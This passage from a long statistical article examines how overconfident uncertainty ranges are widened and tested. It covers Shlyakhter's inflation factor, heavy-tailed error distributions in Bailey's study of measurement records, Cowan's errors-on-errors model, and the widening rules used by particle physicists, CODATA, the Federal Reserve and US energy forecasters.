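In this calculation they treat the new range as a 95% range, although they treated the old UN ranges as 68% ranges when estimating u. They justify this by saying they hope recent forecasts are more reliable. If they had treated the new range as a 68% range too, the corrected 95% range for France would run from about 51.5 to 65.3 million, twice as wide as theirs. The energy record gives little support for their hope, since the ranges in the 1987 edition were no more reliable than those in the 1983 edition.

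### Cancer risk from benzene in soil

Shlyakhter's main worked example is the added lifetime risk of cancer for children who swallow soil contaminated with benzene. The risk is the product of the concentration of benzene in the soil, the amount of soil a child swallows, the time the child is exposed, and the potency of benzene as a carcinogen, divided by the child's body weight. The example assumes exposure on one day a week, 20 weeks a year, for ten years.

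Concentration, soil intake and potency are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. Body weight is normally distributed with a mean of 47 kilograms, and Shlyakhter treats its distribution as well known. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to show how the risk is distributed. Shlyakhter ran 1,000 trials for each of several values of u, also drawing a random t so that the spread of the combined risk could be larger than stated.

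The results appear as curves on a graph, but his inputs are enough to recalculate the upper limits, that is, the level which the risk has a 5% chance of exceeding. (Only one tail counts here, so the relevant factors are those for a 90% range, which leaves 5% on each side.)

| u | Upper limit of the added cancer risk | Compared with u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1.3 in a billion | 1 |
| 1 | about 8.5 in a billion | 6 times |
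| 3 | about 530 in a billion | 400 times |

A factor of 3.8 raises the limit about 400-fold because the widening is done on a logarithmic scale. Before widening, the upper limit is about 8.4 times the middle estimate. Multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by 3.8 raises 8.4 to the power of 3.8. An inflation factor that sounds moderate can therefore shift the limit by several orders of magnitude when experts know a quantity only to within a factor of ten or so. Here, even the highest limit is below one in a million.

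Regulators' older way of being cautious is to use a pessimistic value for every input. Multiplying the upper 95% limits for concentration, intake and potency, and using the lower 5% limit for body weight, gives a risk of 8.8 in a billion, almost the same as with u = 1. Shlyakhter calls the match a coincidence and warns that multiplying upper limits may not be cautious enough in other cases. He adds that u would need to be higher if estimates of lifetime exposure are as unreliable as energy and population projections.

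The calculation assumes that experts understate the spread of benzene concentrations or soil intake as physicists understate their errors. But part of that spread is real variation between children and between places, which surveys can measure directly. Shlyakhter accepts that u will be small where this variation makes up most of the spread and is well known.

### An extreme rise in sea level

The same curves can also correct the probability of exceeding a threshold. In a 1992 letter to *Nature*, *Sea-level rise or fall?*, Shlyakhter and Kammen started from a projected rise of 33 ± 32 centimetres by 2050. They put the chance of a rise of more than a metre at 0.5% under a normal distribution and at 5% with an exponential tail. In his 1994 book chapter, Shlyakhter corrected the chance of a rise of more than 150 centimetres from 5.1 in a million to 1.8%, which he described as 3,400 times greater.

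Neither normal figure follows from a standard deviation of 32 centimetres, which puts the chance of more than 150 centimetres at about 1 in 8,000, or 128 in a million. The explanation is probably in the caption of a graph in Shlyakhter and Kammen's 1993 conference paper, which gives their own fit to the projection as 33 ± 26. Recalculating with both standard deviations, and with the later version of the model for u = 1, gives:

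| Threshold | Standard deviation | Normal distribution | With u = 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 32 cm | 1.8% | 12% | 6 times |
| 100 cm | 26 cm | 0.5% | 8% | 15 times |
| 150 cm | 32 cm | 0.013% | 3.0% | 230 times |
| 150 cm | 26 cm | 0.0003% | 1.4% | 4,200 times |

With a standard deviation of 26 centimetres, the normal distribution gives the letter's 0.5% exactly. The letter's 5% also fits if the half-normal curve is cut off at t = 0, as in the earlier version, instead of at t = 1. The chapter's 5.1 in a million corresponds to a standard deviation of 26.5 centimetres. With the published ±32 centimetres, the correction for a rise of 150 centimetres is about 230-fold instead of 3,400-fold.

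The discrepancy affects the ratio far more than the corrected probability. Changing the standard deviation from 26 to 32 centimetres makes the normal probability 38 times as large but only doubles the corrected one. The ratio is so large mostly because the normal curve falls so quickly. The corrected chance of 1 to 3% is the useful result for someone planning sea defences, and Shlyakhter argues that policy should rest on the corrected figure.

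That figure still depends on u = 1. Shlyakhter had no record of past sea-level projections from which to estimate u, so he borrowed the value from nuclear and particle physics as a lower limit, arguing that models of ice sheets and oceans are unlikely to be more reliable than measurements of particles. The calculation leaves out future population, energy use and emissions, which also affect sea level and for which his records suggest a u of about 3.

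### Shlyakhter's instructions for use

An analyst finds a record of past errors for estimates as similar as possible to the new one, uses it to estimate u, and then widens the range. Shlyakhter admits that most available records are only partly relevant. He suggests sorting scientific models into a few groups by how reliable their past ranges have been, so that an analyst without a suitable record can use the group's default factor.

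The analyst should apply the factor last, after estimating the uncertainty by a standard method, and should state it openly. Shlyakhter follows the International Organization for Standardization's guide to measurement uncertainty on this point. If the factor is stated, a reader who disagrees with it can divide it out and recover the original range. If it isn't, the next user might widen the range again, and two factors of 4.2 would make it nearly 18 times as wide as the original.

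Shlyakhter would often prefer that the experts, rather than the decision-makers, include the factors, choosing one for each probability they claim. The experts know more about the particular study, and he concedes that a default factor ignores such details and widens the ranges of an unusually careful study as much as those of a poor one. Another reason to involve the experts is that, as the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971, an expert who suspects the user of adjusting the answers may start adjusting them in return.

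Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, object that Shlyakhter applies the same inflation to every expert. Their model gives each expert three corrections, one to the central estimate and one to the length of the range on each side of it. They tested it on seven experts who had given 90% ranges for the number of tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. For one expert, 18 of the 26 outcomes fell outside the range. According to the model's middle estimates, this expert's central figures were about 2.5 times too high, and the ranges should have been twice as long on the lower side and nearly eight times as long on the upper side.

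For the following year, this expert's central estimate was 712, with a range from 572 to 865. The corrected estimate is 335, with a range from 2 to 1,490. No inflation factor could have produced this result, because Shlyakhter's model assumes the estimate is unbiased and widens the range without moving the centre. But the correction is only as reliable as the 26 outcomes it is based on, and the model treats these as separate tests even though they are successive values of a single series.

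With data from all seven experts, the model can also correct an expert who has no record, as Shlyakhter's default factors do. A new expert's range of 400 to 500 becomes 38 to 1,202, almost 12 times as wide. Shlyakhter's factor for a 90% range with u = 3 is only 3.8, so a more elaborate method does not necessarily widen ranges less.

### Tails that reach impossible values

An exponential tail has no end, so a widened range can include impossible values. If the construction firm had a u of 3, its 99% range for a project estimated at 100 million would start below zero. Where there is a sharp limit, Shlyakhter recommends cutting off the tail there and scaling up the rest of the distribution so that the probabilities add up to 1. Clemen and Lichtendahl's model instead puts the excess probability at the limit, which is why their corrected ranges start so close to zero.

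Often the limit is not sharp, as Shlyakhter found when he applied the method to the warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A simple formula gives the warming in degrees Celsius as 1.2/(1 − f), where f is the combined strength of feedbacks such as extra water vapour. The climate models of the time gave between 1.9 and 5.2 degrees, so f lay between 0.37 and 0.77. Shlyakhter treated this as a 99% range. With a normal distribution for f, the warming had a 1% chance of exceeding 5 degrees, but with u = 1 it had the same chance of exceeding 10.

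If the best estimate of f is the middle of that range, u = 1 also gives a chance of about 0.6% that f is 1 or more. The formula gives infinite warming at f = 1 and negative warming above it. Shlyakhter noted that other processes would eventually limit the warming, but nobody could say exactly where, so there was no obvious place to cut off the distribution's tail. The same difficulty arises when studies of exposed people make a high health risk unlikely without ruling it out. He wrote that the range should reflect such "fuzzy" limits, but he did not work out how.

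Cutting the tails too early can give equally absurd results. Hammitt and Shlyakhter combined 16 climate experts' judgements of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most gave ranges broadly in line with 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, but one put the minimum at 0.06 degrees and the maximum at 1.0. A standard method of combining opinions multiplies the experts' probabilities, so any value that one expert considers impossible gets zero probability in the result. The combined distribution lay entirely between 0.7 and 1.0 degrees, even though most experts expected far more warming.

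Hammitt and Shlyakhter then replaced the outer 10% on each side of every expert's distribution with an exponential tail, using u = 3, and left the middle 80% unchanged. The combined distribution moved to almost the same place as when they left out the dissenting expert. When they simply averaged the experts' distributions instead, the added tails made almost no difference, because an average still gives weight to a value that one expert excludes if others allow it.

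## Choosing the shape of the tail

Shlyakhter's exponential curve is one of several that make large errors more likely than the normal distribution does. The choice between them often matters little for a 95% range, but far more for a 99% range or for the chance of an outcome far from the estimate. For the construction firm's next project, estimated at 100 million, Shlyakhter's curve with u = 1 gave a 95% range of 61 to 139 million. A version of the Student-t curve that fits many scientific measurements gives 57 to 143 million. But its 99% range is 1 to 199 million, compared with 43 to 157 million for Shlyakhter's curve.

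### What a stretched normal curve leaves out

Doubling the standard deviation of a normal curve makes an error of at least ten stated standard deviations as likely as an error of at least five was before, which is still only about 1 in 1.7 million. A larger multiplier would help, but it would also make the middle of the curve too wide, so the curve would understate how often small errors occur. If most stated standard deviations are about right and a few are badly wrong, no single multiplier can correct both the middle and the tails.

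The Student-t distribution has separate settings for the middle and the tail:

p(x) = C · (1 + x²/(νσ²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

Here C is Γ((ν+1)/2)/(Γ(ν/2)·σ√(νπ)), the constant that makes the total probability 1. The scale σ sets the width of the middle, and ν, the number of degrees of freedom, sets the weight of the tail. For large x, the chance of an error beyond x falls roughly as x^(−ν), so doubling the distance divides the chance by about 2 if ν is 1, 4 if ν is 2 and 8 if ν is 3. As ν grows, the curve approaches the normal distribution.

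With ν = 1, the Student-t distribution is the Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that the statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé, in a dispute with Cauchy in 1853, ridiculed the idea that any sensible instrument could have such errors. The table compares the curves, using σ = 1 for the Student-t and Cauchy. For the exponential, it uses the simplest form, in which the chance of an error beyond x is e^(−x).

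| Curve | Chance of an error beyond 5 | Chance of an error beyond 10 | 95% range reaches | 99% range reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.96 | 2.6 |
| Normal, doubled width | 1.2% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Exponential | 0.7% | 0.0045% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 3.8% | 1.0% | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| Cauchy | 13% | 6.3% | 12.7 | 63.7 |

Part of the difference comes from the curves' overall widths. If an analyst rescaled all four so that their 95% ranges reached 4.3 stated standard deviations, the chance of an error beyond ten stated standard deviations would still be about 1 in 190,000 for the normal curve, 1 in 1,000 for the exponential, 1 in 100 for the Student-t and 1 in 46 for the Cauchy. Counting how many past outcomes fell inside 95% ranges cannot show which curve is right, because the corrected 95% ranges would be identical.

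Shlyakhter also proposed the Lévy stable distributions as an alternative to his exponential. He reasoned that a total error is the sum of many separate errors, ranging from negligible ones to the use of a wrong model, with no upper limit on their size. The sum of many independent errors usually approaches a normal distribution, but if the errors have infinite variance, it approaches a Lévy distribution instead. An exponent α sets the weight of the tail. Setting α = 2 gives the normal distribution, and α = 1 gives the Cauchy. For any α below 2, the chance of an error beyond x falls as x^(−α).

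### 41,000 measurements, compared in pairs

Bailey's *Not Normal* is the largest test of these shapes. It covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. The medical results come from reviews by the Cochrane collaboration and are mostly comparisons of a treatment with a control. The nuclear and particle results come from standard compilations. A fourth group is interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing each other's results.

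Shlyakhter had needed a later, much better measurement to serve as the true value. Bailey instead compared every measurement of a quantity with every other and divided the difference by the combined stated uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If two laboratories report 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4, their results differ by 10 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z is 2. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are normal and independent, z should exceed 1.96 in 5% of pairs. A quantity with ten measurements produces 45 pairs, so Bailey weighted the pairs to keep quantities with many measurements from dominating the result.

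None of the groups came close to a normal distribution. The Student-t fitted best by far, with these results:

| Measurements | Fitted ν | Share of z beyond 5 | z that holds 95% of differences | Divided by 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 1.64 | 12% | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Fundamental constants | 1.81 | 7.8% | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 1.99 | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 2.75 | 2.4% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
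| Medicine | 3.30 | 2.0% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Stable particles only | 3.45 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The constants are a small extra set of seven quantities, and the stable particles are a subset of the particle data that physicists find easier to study. The last column can be used as an inflation factor for 95% ranges. For nuclear and particle physics, it is very close to the 2.0 that Shlyakhter's u = 1 gives, although Bailey used a different method and far more data. The two disagree for 99% ranges. In nuclear physics, 0.9% of differences exceed ten combined uncertainties, so a 99% range would have to be about 3.7 times as wide as a normal distribution implies, while Shlyakhter's factor is 2.2.

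The nuclear data also show what goes wrong with a stretched normal curve. Doubling the curve's width makes its 95% range hold 95% of the differences. But the stretched curve puts 62% of differences beyond one combined uncertainty, compared with an actual 38%, and about one in a million beyond ten, compared with an actual share of nearly one in a hundred.

The factors in the table describe differences between two measurements, but an analyst usually wants to widen the range around a single measurement. If errors were normal, the same factor would apply to both. With heavy tails the factors differ, because either measurement in a pair may be badly wrong, so a large difference is more likely than a large error in one measurement. Bailey used simulations to estimate the distribution of single errors that would produce the observed differences. His rounded results imply a factor of about 4.0 for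 interlaboratory comparisons and about 1.7 for nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine.

Even these factors may be too small, because subtracting one measurement from another cancels any error they share. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together agree better than those published further apart, which suggests shared methods or a reluctance to publish surprising results. In the interlaboratory comparisons, the laboratories had no expected value to conform to, and the tails were the heaviest.

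Old, careless work does not explain the tails. Restricting the data to measurements since 2000 made little difference in most fields, and quantities with at least ten measurements did no better than the rest. Selective publication cannot produce such tails from normal errors either, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false five-standard-deviation result they published.

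### Exponential or power law?

Four earlier studies of nuclear and particle data, including those of Bukhvostov and Shlyakhter, reported exponential tails. Bailey objects that all four left out some measurements. The largest, by M. Jeng in 2007, used almost the same pairwise method on 315 quantities, but dropped the 20% of data that disagreed most with the rest. Even after these exclusions, each study had more errors beyond about five standard deviations than an exponential curve allows.

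A rough calculation shows how much Shlyakhter's exclusions could matter. In a record of 340 errors, as many as he had from physics, his curve with u = 1 predicts about 16 errors beyond four standard deviations and a Student-t with ν = 2 predicts about 19, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. Beyond ten standard deviations, his curve predicts practically no errors and the Student-t predicts about three, but he had removed any errors that large before fitting the curve.

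Bailey's record has the opposite weakness, since it includes plain blunders. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. An uncertainty of 0.0006% is absurdly small for such a measurement, so an alert reader would have rejected the result without knowing the right answer. Other huge errors are harder to spot. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the cause to a mistaken assumption about part of the apparatus. An analyst who wants a factor for results that have passed a basic check should remove from the record only the errors that such a check would catch.

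A mixture could also imitate a power law. If each quantity had exponential errors but some experimenters understated their uncertainties far more than others, the combined record would have a heavier tail than any of its parts. Bailey considers this possible but thinks it would require wild variations in the accuracy of stated uncertainties. There is some variation of this kind, since removing Newton's constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, raises the fitted ν for the fundamental constants from 1.8 to 3.2. But if a user cannot tell whether a new estimate belongs with the good cases or the bad ones, the errors to expect are those of the whole mixture, so the heavier tail is the right one to use.

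In this test, the Lévy curves were 4 to 30 times worse than the Student-t by the usual measure of misfit. Part of the reason may be that their tails can't have an exponent between 2 and 3.5, where the particle and medical data lie. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interlaboratory data have an exponent below 2 and the Lévy curves fitted them worse too.

Bailey also suggests why errors might follow a Student-t. Shlyakhter's exponential tail comes from a half-normal distribution for t, the ratio of the true standard deviation to the stated one. If the chance of exceeding t instead falls as t^(−ν), the result can be a Student-t. Bailey argues that experimenters' checks catch large hidden errors more often than small ones. If hidden errors initially follow a power law, those that survive the checks produce nearly a Student-t, and ν rises with the number of independent checks. A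 ν of 2 or 3 would then mean that experimenters manage very few truly independent checks.

This account is plausible, but it starts by assuming a power law. Bailey defends the assumption by pointing to software faults, power cuts and industrial accidents, whose sizes also follow power laws. The fit to the data is better evidence for the Student-t than this analogy is.

### Laboratories that know their own errors

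The heavy tail is not universal. Bailey separately examined comparisons among six leading national laboratories in Germany, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France. For physical standards such as length, mass and electrical units, the fitted ν was 9.9 ± 2.6, and the middle of the curve was slightly narrower than the stated uncertainties implied. Together, this ν and the narrower middle give a 95% range of ±2.0 combined uncertainties, so the inflation factor is almost exactly 1.

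The same six laboratories did much worse in chemical analysis, for example when measuring mercury in salmon or chromium in steel. For this work ν was 2.1, and the fitted curve implies a factor of 2.9. An analyst who chose a factor by the laboratory's reputation would be badly wrong for one of the two kinds of work. The physical standards benefit from regular comparisons and shared methods, which help laboratories agree but can hide a common error. Participants also sometimes withhold bad results. In one comparison of standards, they left a quantity out of the publication because some laboratories had reported incorrect values.

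Recent measurements of stable particles are another partial exception, with a ν of 7.6. More than a third of them came from two very similar experiments, so their agreement might have reflected shared methods. But Bailey found no significant difference between the measurements from those two experiments and the rest.

### Error bars with their own error bars

Shlyakhter's factor widens a range after the analysis is complete. Some particle physicists instead include doubt about the stated uncertainties in the analysis, an approach called "errors on errors". Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, treats the stated variance as an estimate of an unknown true variance. This estimate follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities, centred on the true value. The analyst chooses r, which is roughly the relative uncertainty of the stated standard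 deviation. If r is 0.5, the error bar is itself uncertain by about 50%.

The gamma distribution is exactly right if the experimenter calculated the variance from n repeated readings with normal errors. In that case

r = 1/√(2(n − 1))

and the error, divided by the stated standard deviation, follows a Student-t with

ν = n − 1 = 1/(2r²)

An r of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an error bar calculated from three readings, and gives ν = 2. Physicists often estimate an uncertainty from the difference between two methods, which is equivalent to using two readings and gives an r of 0.71 and a Cauchy distribution. Applying the formula in reverse to Bailey's fitted values of ν gives an r between about 0.4 and 0.55. By this measure, published error bars are about as reliable as ones calculated from three or four readings.

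For a single estimate, the method does little more than replace the normal range with a Student-t range. It becomes more useful when an analyst combines several measurements that disagree. The standard method chooses the average that minimises the sum of the squared normalised errors, x². Cowan's model replaces each square for an uncertain error bar with

(1 + 1/(2r²)) · ln(1 + 2r²x²)

With r = 0.5, an error of five standard deviations adds 7.8 to the sum instead of 25, so one measurement that disagrees with the rest has much less influence on the average.

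Cowan illustrates this with five measurements, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a random error of 1 and a systematic error of 1. Their average is 10.00 ± 0.63. He then changes the middle value from 10 to 20:

| Method | Average without the outlier | Average with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.00 ± 0.63 | 12.00 ± 0.63 |
| Systematic errors made 20% larger | 10.00 ± 0.70 | 12.00 ± 0.70 |
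| Systematic errors 20% uncertain (r = 0.2) | 10.00 ± 0.65 | 10.75 ± 0.78 |

Making every systematic error 20% larger widens the range by the same amount whether or not the five measurements agree, and the outlier still pulls the average up to 12. Treating the size of each error bar as uncertain moves the average back towards the other four values and widens the range mainly when the measurements disagree.

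In 1999, Giulio D'Agostini proposed a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a probability distribution to the true standard deviation instead of to the stated one. Mishima and Oda (2025), in *Implementing Errors on Errors*, show that each setting in one version corresponds to a setting in the other, so the two schools of statistics can use the same model, though they may still choose different settings. D'Agostini's recommended values assume that stated standard deviations are right on average, and they make the 95% range about 1.2 times the normal width. Mishima and Oda prefer a condition on the variances that matches Cowan's model. With r = 0.5, that condition makes the range 2.2 times the normal width.

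The probability of an extreme error depends on both the size of the uncertainty in the error bar and the shape the analyst assumes for it. *Errors on Errors*, a seminar talk by Cowan (2019), described a Bayesian variant with a gamma distribution for the factor by which the standard deviation is wrong. With a 50% uncertainty, the chance of an error beyond four standard deviations rises from 0.0063% to 0.65%. The Student-t with r = 0.5 gives 5.7%, almost nine times higher.

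### Recent tests on collider data

Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, applied the model to 15 measurements of the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. The standard average is 172.51 ± 0.33 billion electronvolts. Treating the size of the largest systematic error as 50% uncertain widened the range by about 10%, and doing the same for other errors hardly changed it. These effects were small because the measurements agreed well.

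They then added an invented measurement of 174.5, with a random error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 0.5. The standard method gave 172.91 ± 0.29, a narrower range than before, even though the new measurement disagreed with the rest. When they treated its systematic error as uncertain, the average moved back towards the original value and the range grew by up to 25%.

A newer application, *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data* (Canonero, Cowan and colleagues, 2026), reanalyses 1,145 measurements from HERA, a collider in Germany that smashed electrons and positrons into protons. Physicists use these data to work out how quarks and gluons share the proton's momentum. If the theory and the error bars were right, the total misfit should be about 1,131, give or take 48. The standard analysis gives 1,363, well outside that range.

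The team first looked for the largest effect that uncertain error bars could plausibly have. From 169 systematic errors, they picked the seven that reduced the misfit most when r was 0.6. The misfit fell to 1,306, mostly because of one of the seven. Some ranges became up to 25% wider, but the central results barely moved. In a second analysis, they chose r from earlier information about how physicists had estimated each error. They set it to 0.6 for seven errors, 0.3 for 40 and zero for the other 122, which reduced the misfit to 1,328.

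Neither analysis removes the disagreement. The 169 errors make up only about a quarter of the total uncertainty, and the rest cannot be treated the same way with the published data. Some of the disagreement may also come from the theory. A more flexible formula for the proton's contents, with ordinary error bars, reduced the misfit to 1,301, a slightly larger reduction than the seven uncertain errors produced. An analyst who blamed every disagreement on understated uncertainty would therefore sometimes widen the ranges when the model was wrong, which would hide the mistake.

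The analyst has to supply r in all these applications. Cowan suggests asking the people who estimated the systematic errors, and warns against turning to the model only after a poor fit. If those people don't know r, Canonero and Cowan recommend showing the result for a range of values. The analyst could also choose r from an error record like Bailey's, although that record reflects whole measurements and not the separate systematic errors within them.

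### When the average never settles

A Student-t has infinite variance if ν is 2 or less, as ν is for Bailey's nuclear and interlaboratory data. The ranges are still finite. With ν = 2, a 95% range ends at 4.3 stated standard deviations, and the average absolute error is 1.4. But the average squared error grows without limit as larger errors are included. It is 3.3 for errors up to 10 standard deviations, 7.9 for errors up to 100, and 12.5 for errors up to 1,000.

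Infinite variance matters if the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. The expected harm is then infinite or, if something limits it, depends mostly on that limit. Infinite variance also undermines the crude rule of multiplying the next standard deviation by the root mean square of past errors. The root mean square tends to keep growing as the record gets longer, and a few extreme errors largely determine it. In the energy projections, for example, errors above ten standard deviations accounted for almost all of the average squared error.

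The Cauchy distribution has no expected value. The average of 100 independent Cauchy errors is as widely spread as a single one, so averaging more measurements doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Uncertainties also combine differently. If two measurements each have an uncertainty of 1, their difference has an uncertainty of 1.4 under a normal distribution and 2 under a Cauchy.

Working with logarithms makes the problem worse, because a moderate error in the logarithm is an enormous error in the quantity itself. If the logarithm follows a Student-t, the expected value of the quantity is infinite for every ν. Even Shlyakhter's exponential tail can make it infinite. In his benzene example, the logarithm of the cancer risk has a stated standard deviation of about 1.29, so the risk at x standard deviations above the middle is proportional to e^(1.29x). With u = 1, the probability falls only as e^(−x).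 The risk grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected risk is infinite unless the analyst caps the risk at 1. A simulation with 1,000 trials would still give a finite average, but that average could change greatly from one run to the next. The upper limit of 8.5 in a billion does not have this problem, because it depends on how often the risk exceeds that level and not on how far.

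## Widening rules in use, and how they fared on later outcomes

Institutions that publish uncertain numbers often have their own rules for widening the ranges around them, and most of these rules are simpler than Shlyakhter's factors. Particle physicists widen the uncertainty on an average when the measurements behind it disagree. Central banks and energy analysts use the errors of past forecasts to set the ranges around new ones. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists have sometimes kept a range unchanged and lowered the probability assigned to it, which has the same effect as widening it. Only a few of these rules have been tested against later outcomes.

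### Widening when measurements disagree

The Particle Data Group averages all the good measurements of a quantity, giving each a weight of one over the square of its stated standard deviation. It then checks how much they scatter:

S = √(χ²/(N − 1))

N is the number of measurements, and χ² is the sum of their squared normalised errors, calculated using the average in place of the true value. If the stated standard deviations are right, S should be close to 1. The group multiplies the standard deviation of the average by S when S is larger than 1 and leaves it unchanged when S is smaller.

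Cowan's example has five measurements of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a combined standard deviation of 1.41. Their scale factor S is 1.12, which widens the uncertainty on their average of 10.00 from ±0.63 to ±0.71. Replacing the 10 with 20 raises S to 3.35 and changes the average to 12.00 ± 2.12. The 95% range is 7.8 to 16.2, which includes 10, the average of the other four measurements.

The rule widens a range only when the measurements disagree with one another. The six measurements of particle decays that Henrion and Fischhoff describe agreed reasonably well, so a scale factor would have widened the range very little, even though the average was off by about seven standard deviations.

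How well a scale factor works also depends on which measurements go into the average. In 2010 the Particle Data Group gave the neutron's lifetime as 885.7 ± 0.8 seconds. It had left out a 2005 vessel measurement of 878.5 ± 0.8 because it was so far from the others. The group warned that its average was suspect but did not widen the stated uncertainty to reflect this. Today's value of 878.3 is about nine standard deviations from that average. A rough calculation that includes the 2005 result gives an average of about 882 and a scale factor of about 2.6, which makes the standard deviation about 1.5 seconds. Today's value would then have been about two and a half standard deviations away, still outside a 95% range but by much less.

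CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the physical constants, fits many constants at once and widens uncertainties more selectively. According to BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, the 2022 fit used 133 input data to determine 79 constants. If the stated uncertainties were right, χ² should have been about 54 (133 − 79). It was 106.1, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A single scale factor for the whole fit would be √(106.1/54), or 1.40.

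The committee widened the uncertainties only in the groups of data that disagreed, rather than widening all of them by a factor of 1.40, until every result was within two standard deviations of the fitted value. The expansion factors were 1.7 for measurements on hydrogen, deuterium and their muonic forms, and 2.5 for data on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism.

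NIST's *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) widens the uncertainty in Newton's gravitational constant by a factor of 3.9, unchanged from 2018 because there were no relevant new measurements. It gives the constant as 6.67430 ± 0.00015, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². Without the widening, the standard deviation would be about 0.00004.

Earlier editions can be roughly checked against today's value. The 1986 value, 6.67259 ± 0.00085, was 2.0 standard deviations from it. The 1998 edition raised the standard deviation to 0.010, nearly twelve times the 1986 figure, largely because of the German result that later proved mistaken. Today's value lies within one standard deviation of the recommended value in that edition and in each one since, but the editions share many measurements, so these agreements are not independent. In hindsight the 1998 widening was excessive,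 because the recommended value was off by only 0.0013. A rule that widens the range when measurements disagree will do so whether one laboratory has blundered or the other measurements have a real problem.

### Placing old forecast errors around a new forecast

Forecasters rarely have repeated measurements of next year's inflation, but they do have old forecasts. W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the simplest way of using them in 1971. The analyst collects past errors made at the same distance into the future, finds their percentiles and places them around the new forecast. If the error e is the forecast minus the actual value, divided by the actual value, then a 90% range around a forecast F runs

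from F/(1 + e₉₅) to F/(1 + e₅)

where e₅ and e₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of past errors. Suppose 5% of past forecasts were at least 10% too low and another 5% were at least 25% too high. A new forecast of 100 then gets a range of 80 to 111.

An empirical prediction interval of this kind replaces the forecaster's range instead of multiplying it. That helps when the forecaster gave no range or a meaningless one, but it discards whatever the forecaster knew about the case, such as an approaching election or a war. An inflation factor keeps that knowledge, since a forecaster who is more unsure than usual still gets a wider range than usual.

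The US Federal Reserve uses past forecast errors as a benchmark for uncertainty. It calculates the root mean squared errors of several private and government forecasters over the past twenty years and averages them, as Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) describe in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. Since November 2007, the members of its policy committee have said whether they consider their own forecasts more or less uncertain than this benchmark. If the typical error for next year's growth were 2 percentage points, a forecast of 2% would get a range of 0 to 4%. If errors are normally distributed, a range of one root mean squared error on each side should contain the outcome about 70% of the time.

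The financial crisis tested the scheme soon after it was introduced. The committee's projections of November 2007 put unemployment at the end of 2009 at just under 5%, but it turned out to be about 10%. The previous twenty years had been unusually calm, so the errors from those years were a poor guide to a miss that large. With the crisis included in the record, Reifschneider and Tulip find considerably more uncertainty about economic activity and interest rates than before the crisis. A rolling record adjusts only after a shock, too late to widen the ranges on forecasts already made.

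### US energy projections from 2003 to 2014

Shlyakhter and his colleagues built a distribution from the errors of US energy projections but never checked its coverage on later projections. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested this approach most directly, in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. They used 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They set up each method on the years 1985 to 2002, then tested it on the 2003 to 2014 editions, excluding 2009, with outcomes up to 2015.

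They compared four ways of putting a distribution around the published reference projection:

| Method | Source of the spread | Centre | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve from forecast errors | standard deviation of past errors | reference projection | 9 quantities |
| Past errors, recentred | percentiles of past errors | reference projection | 4 quantities |
| Normal curve from history | how much the quantity itself changed over equal spans | reference projection | 3 quantities |
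| Past errors as they stand | percentiles of past errors | reference projection, shifted by the typical past error | 2 quantities |

The ranking uses a score that penalises a distribution for being far from the outcome and for being too spread out. The normal curve based on forecast errors was best or second best for 14 of the 18 quantities, and it beat the agency's published scenarios significantly for almost all of them. The range between the lowest and highest scenarios contained only 14% of the outcomes on average.

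That figure also allows a check on Shlyakhter's work. He treated the gap between low and high projections as a 68% range and described the errors by a curve with u = 3, which implies that about 30% of outcomes should fall inside that range. The later share was less than half of that, so even his pessimistic value of u overstated the share of outcomes near the middle of the distribution for these quantities and years. Part of the reason may be that he left out about a quarter of the energy sectors because their errors were too large. If the errors were normal and centred on the reference, the scenario ranges would have had to be nearly 6 times as wide to hold 68% of outcomes, and 11 times as wide to hold 95%.

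The normal curve did surprisingly well, given how badly it fits large collections of errors. Kaack and colleagues warn that it may understate extreme outcomes. But their record has only about 30 data points per quantity, and far fewer for projections many years ahead. Percentiles taken from so few errors depend heavily on one or two of them, whereas a standard deviation uses them all. The score also rewards fitting the bulk of the distribution, and very little can be learned from eleven editions about events that happen one time in a hundred. So the test supports the normal curve for a 50% or 80% range but doesn't show which curve to use for a 99% range.

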